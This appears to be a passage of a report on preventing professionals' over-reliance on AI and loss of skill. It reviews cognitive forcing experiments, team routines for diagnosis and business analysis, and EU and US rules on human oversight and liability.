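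Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument did best, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Some of their gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. On cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage. It still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

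The ranked list looks risky. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so a doctor stops looking for a sixth. However, the comparison is based on seven wrong diagnoses with the list and four with the step-by-step argument, and these were not all the same cases. A list may also do less harm with a more accurate model.

Explanations take time to read. The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words, three times as long as the diagnosis alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A useful explanation therefore points the doctor to something she can check quickly, such as a blood result or a spot on the scan.

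### Answering before seeing the advice

People may also accept an explanation without thinking it through. Cognitive forcing is designed to make them stop and think, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared answering first with a 30-second wait and with a button that showed the AI's advice on request.

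The experiment included 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
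| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. That gap could be chance, but people who think for themselves may also reject some good advice. If both the gain when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right are real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that erred in fewer than about one case in five. That is a good reason to use forcing only where a missed error would do serious harm, or as practice.

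The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software by how much its doctors like it may choose badly. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

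Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, where three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues gave people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. This reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts, where a full explanation may be easy to check.

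### Whose opinion comes first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion averaged 82% and those who saw it first averaged 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient.

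Answering first therefore does not always lead to better decisions. The AI alone scored 87%, so most physicians could improve by moving towards its answer, and those who had already committed to their own may have been slower to do so. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects better against bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped doctors mainly if they came before the doctors had formed their own ideas. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. The better order may depend on how much more accurate the AI is than the person using it.

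Physicians may also have benefited less from answering first because the system tended to repeat their suggestions. When it had their answers, the next steps it suggested fully overlapped with theirs in 52% of the sampled cases, compared with 24% when it answered first. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has written that answer. In the trial, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference rose to a minute and a half when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

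### Training

Training is easy to arrange, but the evidence that it prevents over-reliance is weak. In the trials described earlier, errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, and a short introduction to GPT-4 did not help consultants with the misleading case. Participants in the warning trial had also been trained, but the warnings still improved their scores, so they had been making some avoidable mistakes despite the training.

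*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with a chatbot exercise. Such exercises seem more promising than lectures alone if they let students accept a wrong answer and then find out what they missed. Training 40 doctors for 20 hours each takes 800 hours of staff time, about five months' work for one doctor, and a hospital would probably have to repeat the training as the software changes.

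### Scheduled work without AI, and rotation

Regular sessions without AI should give people practice in the work the software normally does. The colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence, and they conflict. Doctors in both Japan and Poland kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. Neither study compared them with doctors who used AI for every patient, so neither can show whether the examinations without AI protected anyone's skill, or how many would be enough.

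Having doctors work without AI can deprive patients of a large benefit. At the rates in the Swedish screening trial, reading 1,000 women's mammograms without AI would take about 920 more readings and find one or two fewer cancers. A department can avoid most of that loss by having a doctor record her reading without AI and then running the software before the report goes out. She may search less carefully if she knows the software will check her work, so someone should also score her original reading and tell her what she missed.

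Rotation means moving staff between work with and without AI, or between using a system and checking it. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A department could therefore have staff take short turns at checking, with no phone or other duties. Rotation would also have helped the accounting firm AccComp, which relied on one "key user" who then left. These benefits are inferred from other evidence, not from trials of rotation.

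An alternative is to keep a small group that always works without AI. In Lambiotte's model, the skill of such people helped a population return to unassisted work much more than the fading skill of AI users did. But a hospital that lost its software would need enough practised staff for every shift, which is an argument for giving everyone some practice.

### Second readers

A second reader helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. In Skitka's flight experiments, pairs made no fewer errors than people working alone, perhaps because both members saw the same faulty aid.

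In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers without AI typically found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed, while readers with AI found 39%. If two readers made mistakes independently and a cancer counted as found when either spotted it, two readers with AI would find 63% of these cancers, fewer than one reader without it. One reader with AI and one without would find 82%. Real readers tend to overlook the same faint tumours, so both pairs would do somewhat worse than this, but the comparison favours hiding the AI's output from one reader.

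A second reader roughly doubles the reading time and can add false alarms, so few departments could assign one to every case. The Swedish programme used two readers only for scans with the highest AI score. This uses their time sensibly, but if the software scores a cancer as low risk, only one reader checks the scan, and that reader has seen the low score.

### Better decisions or lasting skill

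*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. The trials of warnings, explanations and having people answer before they see the AI's answer are of little help in choosing between safeguards, because they did not test how people performed without AI months later.

A remedy can improve today's decisions and still weaken skill. With coloured lights, for example, the software judges for the doctor which answers are doubtful, and if she examines only the red cases, she gets less practice on the rest. Giving her own answer first may do little for today's accuracy, but it makes her work out a diagnosis. This should help preserve her skill, especially if she later learns the right answer, but the trials have not shown that it does.

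The best evidence that design can protect learning comes from the Turkish school trial, in which pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. They were learning new mathematics, though, which is different from keeping a skill that took years to build. Riedl and Bogert, cited by De Jong, followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved depended on how they used AI feedback. The players chose how to use it, so the keener ones may have improved anyway. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that AI tools should be designed to keep clinicians reasoning for themselves, but this proposal still needs testing.

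De Jong also warns that people may learn to click through a prompt they see every day, as they do with other repeated alerts. Someone who reflects only when the software prompts her may come to depend on the prompt. An employer with productivity targets also has a reason to buy a rival product that doesn't have the delay.

### A routine for a diagnostic team

A team that handles 40 cases a day could adopt the following routine, leaving out urgent cases. The frequencies are suggestions.

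| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| For a random one in five cases, the doctor writes her diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The AI does not see hers. | Trials of answering first, with mixed results |
| The AI gives one diagnosis, with reasons she can check against the scan or record. | One experiment, using GPT-4 |
| A warning marks doubtful answers, once the team has tested it on past cases. | One trial, using planted errors |
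| If she and the AI disagree about something serious, a colleague reads the case without seeing either opinion. | Inferred from the mammography experiment, no trial of this step |
| Once a month, she works a session without AI. The team runs the AI before her reports go out. | Colonoscopy studies, which conflict |

At the pace in the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first on eight cases would add about 8 to 12 minutes a day across the team. The monthly session will probably take more time. A team that doesn't have time for the whole routine could start with the randomly chosen one in five cases, because it can also use those answers to measure how often its doctors abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

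### A routine for a business team

Business analysts can often catch a mistake before the AI writes anything by checking its plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of getting people to check a plan, with 214 participants doing writing tasks. The AI presented its plan along with a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

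Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the question about changing a step seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have been worse. Yet participants thought that question was more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they prefer is a poor way for a manager to choose between them.

At the furniture retailer described earlier, the AI might plan to compare the northern region's total sales in the two quarters. An analyst who has to list the plan's assumptions may well write "the same shops were open both times", and can then check that with one phone call.

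| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The analyst writes down her own explanation or forecast before asking the AI. | Cognitive forcing experiments, mostly on other tasks |
| She lists the assumptions in the AI's plan and checks the one that matters most. | One experiment on writing tasks |
| For a forecast, colleagues compare their own figures before seeing the AI's. | Partly the experiment on Nvidia's share price |
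| Someone who has not seen the draft recalculates a key figure from the raw data and looks up every reference. | The Deloitte case and general reasoning, no trial |
| Each month, a different analyst answers one question without AI. | The AccComp case, no trial |

Prompts to reflect may not help with every kind of mistake. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults worked through four scenarios designed to trigger common biases, such as sticking with a project because of the money already spent on it. Some had no AI, and others saw its advice automatically, on request, or in a form that encouraged reflection. AI could reduce the biases, but how much depended on the bias and on how it gave the advice.

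The whole routine would be excessive for a weekly stock report, where checking the plan's main assumption is probably enough. It makes more sense for a decision that is expensive to reverse, such as closing shops in the north.

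## Who is responsible for preventing dependence, and what do the rules require?

The developer of an AI system, the organisation that uses it and the professional who makes the decision share responsibility for preventing dependence. The European Union has the most explicit rules. From late 2027, developers of certain systems will have to help users stay aware of automation bias, and employers will have to put competent people in charge of oversight. American rules focus on whether a clinician can review the reasons for a system's advice. None of the rules described below for AI in medicine or business requires anyone to measure how well professionals work without AI.

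### Which systems the rules cover

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and essential services. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The draft is not binding, but regulators are likely to follow it.

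Most diagnostic software is high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU medical device law puts it in class IIa or higher. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification Guidelines Medical Device Guide* explains that AI devices in these classes qualify automatically, since an outside body has to assess them before sale. Class I devices, which makers certify themselves, generally do not qualify.

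In business, Annex III includes software that ranks job applicants or scores a person's creditworthiness. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* points out that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a company can't avoid the rules by having a manager approve each result. Annex III does not include sales forecasts, market research or board papers.

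The table applies the EU and American rules to some typical systems.

| System | High-risk in the EU? | Medical device in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks cancers on mammograms | Yes, duties from August 2028 | Yes |
| Alert that calls for urgent treatment of sepsis | Yes, duties from August 2028 | Yes |
| Assistant sold to doctors for diagnosing from written notes | Probably, duties from August 2028 | Not if it meets the four conditions below |
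| General chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software that scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes, duties from December 2027 | No |
| Assistant that explains a fall in sales | No | No |

The rules leave a large gap around general chatbots. They classify a system by its developer's intended use, so a chatbot on a doctor's own phone can influence her diagnoses without legally counting as a diagnostic system. The Philips survey found that using one's own AI tools at work is common. A hospital that formally adopts a general chatbot for diagnosis may take on a developer's duties.

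The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Even then, older systems may be exempt. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties as long as the design doesn't change. The software that staff have used longest, and are most likely to depend on, could therefore remain exempt for years.

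Medical devices may also get lighter treatment. The Omnibus negotiators decided against moving device law to a part of Annex I where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate reform of device law, proposed by the Commission on 16 December 2025, that includes the same move. The Act would then apply to such devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will relax particular duties, potentially including human oversight, because product law already gives equal protection.

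### What developers have to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the version of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
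- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely

Article 14's requirement is unusually specific for a law, but being aware of a bias protects people only weakly against it. In Skitka's flight experiments, students knew that the automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. A developer could try to meet the requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual, or by marking doubtful answers with warnings it has tested on doctors. The tested warnings would probably do more good, but Article 14 does not specify how much over-reliance is acceptable or how to test for it.

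Article 14 also does not mention loss of skill. AccComp's program was almost always right, and a warning about its errors would not have taught the accountants how to track depreciation.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Except in some police and border work, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, which the Act does not require for a diagnosis.

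In the United States, a developer first has to establish whether its software is a medical device at all. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its interpretation of that exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and replaced the revision on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

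1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

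Software that reads scans or colonoscopy video fails the first condition and remains a device. An assistant that suggests diagnoses from a written record can avoid being classed as one. Software that gives a single diagnosis instead of a list fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One FDA example is a single diagnosis offered when the alternatives are highly improbable.

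The fourth condition is the most relevant to over-reliance. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The output should also flag missing patient information, such as test results. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its output. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

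This explains why software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt from regulation, while software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. The boundary between these cases is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

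The condition concerns whether a doctor could review the advice, not whether she does or how well. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning still followed some of its wrong diagnoses. A doctor whose skill has faded is less able to judge the same reasons. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but a test before launch cannot show whether they still can after five years of use.

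The guidance is meant to tell developers which software the agency will supervise. It is not legally binding, and preserving skill is not its purpose. Asking for reasons is still useful, because a skilled doctor can check a reason against the patient's record more easily than a bare diagnosis.

The FDA may take a different approach to devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on assessing them in a similar way to how physicians are evaluated, Owens reports. Examining the AI alone could show how often it errs, but not how often doctors using it would catch those errors.

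### What hospitals and other employers have to do

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

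A hospital that expects a radiologist to check 100 AI-read scans in an hour is arguably not giving her the support that Article 26 requires. A junior analyst who cannot reject a credit score without her manager's permission lacks the required authority. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and it does not specify how they should assess someone's competence or whether they should reassess it later.

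Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between developers and deployers, in a way that does not match its causes. The developer has to make users aware of automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads and how often phone calls interrupt her. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. A hospital could therefore undo much of the benefit of a careful design by overloading its staff, as the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests.

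Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be long enough to investigate an accident, but it is too short to study loss of skill, which may take years. The logs may also leave out the doctor's first answer, and without it the hospital cannot tell whether the system changed her mind.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the broadest of these duties because it applies to every organisation that develops or uses AI at work, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Union has made explicit that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

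The duty was weakened because companies, especially small ones, had found the stricter version burdensome. Training has done little to prevent over-reliance in experiments, so the change may make little difference to over-reliance. AI literacy is also a different skill from the one at risk. A radiologist may know how her software works and what its error rate is, and still be unable to find a nodule without it.

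Diaz reports that American hospitals have voluntarily started to add safeguards against loss of skill. The FDA guidance does not require these safeguards because it covers software rather than how hospitals organise their staff. Their success will depend on whether hospitals test their doctors without AI, and each hospital would have to pay for the testing time itself.

### Banks and other businesses

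Banks have had rules about depending on models for longer than hospitals have. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The agencies asked banks to check models before use, monitor them afterwards and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough independence to object, knowledge to find the faults and influence to get them fixed.

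This is closer than AI literacy to the skill that matters, because a person who cannot analyse a loan without the model will struggle to challenge the model. But the reviewers are usually specialists, so a bank can have excellent model reviewers while its loan officers forget how to judge a borrower.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans for technology failures at least once a year. They must also have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function, and consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. European supervisors can oversee the most critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named the first 19.

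These rules address the danger of many firms losing the same system at once, which the AI Act largely leaves out. They do not necessarily protect human skill, though. A bank that can switch from one supplier's AI to another's within a day is well prepared for an outage, even if none of its staff could do the work by hand. Relying on a second system is sensible for many tasks, because it may be cheaper and more reliable than keeping people in practice. It helps less if both systems make the same error, because a person then has to notice it.

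Under Article 26, banks that use high-risk AI meet the monitoring duty by complying with financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the protection then depends on how well those older rules deal with AI.

Much business analysis falls under no specific rule. If the furniture retailer described earlier were based in the EU, the AI Act would require it to support its staff's AI literacy, but would not require anyone to check the explanation that weak demand caused the fall in sales. Its directors would still have their general duty to act with care, and a consultant's client can demand its money back, but these remedies work only if somebody discovers the error.

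There is a reasonable case for leaving it that way. A wrong sales forecast mostly harms the company that relied on it, so the company already has a reason to be careful. A rule for every spreadsheet would also cost far more than it saved. The case is weaker when other people bear the loss, for example if the retailer closes two profitable shops and dismisses their staff.

### What professionals answer for

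Individual doctors remain responsible for their decisions, and their profession wants to keep it that way. In an August 2026 press release, the American Medical Association (AMA) distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. In a framework published later that month, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society accept that individual tasks will change as technology advances. According to Owens, the framework presents three responsibilities as enduring: human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the responsible use of technology.

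Doctors can exercise clinical judgement only if they still have it, and most physicians in the association's survey were concerned that trainees would lose skills. Keeping judgement as a permanent responsibility is therefore a good reason to protect training time, but that alone does not provide the time. The framework also lacks the force of law because a professional association wrote it.

A doctor may face a malpractice claim whether she rejects an AI's finding or acts on it. Suppose the software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist dismisses it as a scar and it turns out to be cancer. The patient's lawyer can argue that she ignored a correct warning. If she instead orders a biopsy, the spot is harmless and the needle punctures the patient's lung, the lawyer can argue that she relied on the software instead of her own judgment. Courts ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have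 done, and for a new AI system there may be no settled answer. Owens writes that the question of who is liable for an AI's errors remains largely unaddressed.

Two experiments give some idea of how jurors might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not show similar leniency to doctors who rejected the advice.

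Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told participants about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had found the brain bleed, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the shares were about 79% and 64%. For the brain bleed, participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI's alarms were false.

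The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's correct answer made her look more careless. If doctors expect this, they have a reason to accept the software's alarms even when they disagree. Legal pressure may therefore encourage over-reliance even though the rules call for independent judgement. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording how many false alarms its software raises, so that a jury could see why a careful doctor might dismiss one.

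In these online experiments, people judged a short written case without hearing expert witnesses or discussing it with other jurors. The radiologist in Bernstein's experiment had always missed something, so it did not test whether jurors would be more lenient towards a doctor who followed a false alarm.

Developers will carry more of the liability in Europe. Revised EU rules will explicitly treat software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They give developers more reason to prevent errors, but no more reason to help doctors maintain their skills. A doctor may still face a claim over an error she could not have caught.

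### Does a human in the loop ensure competence?

Critics argue that human-oversight rules provide someone to blame without ensuring that this person can do the job. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car takes the impact in a crash. Bainbridge had described much the same problem in automated factories decades earlier.

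The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues supports the objection. A hospital could have put any of the experienced readers in charge of oversight and shown that they were qualified. But it could not have learned from their qualifications that they would be more likely to miss a cancer the software failed to mark than if they had worked alone.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the EU rules place the duty on the organisation as well as the individual. If a hospital assigns oversight to someone who lacks the skill, time or authority for it, the hospital breaches Article 26, whatever happens to the doctor in a malpractice case. Removing the human would also remove the person who can switch off a failing system or dismiss its false alarms, as radiologists did in Swedish breast screening.

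That reply is good where people improve on the AI, but whether they do so in diagnosis in general is disputed. It also depends on someone checking that the overseer is competent. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people who "have" the necessary competence, which a regulator could reasonably read as a continuing duty. But a hospital might offer a medical degree and a certificate from an AI course as proof, and neither shows whether a doctor can still find a tumour that the software has not marked.

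Rules in other areas come closer to requiring such proof. American airline pilots must pass regular checks that include flying an approach by hand with a simulated engine failure. American radiologists who read mammograms must interpret at least 960 every two years to remain qualified, and their clinics must review how their readings turned out. However, the mammography rule does not require any of the readings to be done without AI, so a radiologist could meet the minimum without ever searching a scan that the software had not already marked.

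Regulators could change that by requiring doctors to do some of those readings without AI and asking hospitals to report detection rates for the unassisted readings. As with the tests described earlier, regulators would have to pool results from many doctors or several years, and let hospitals run the software before the report on each reading goes out.
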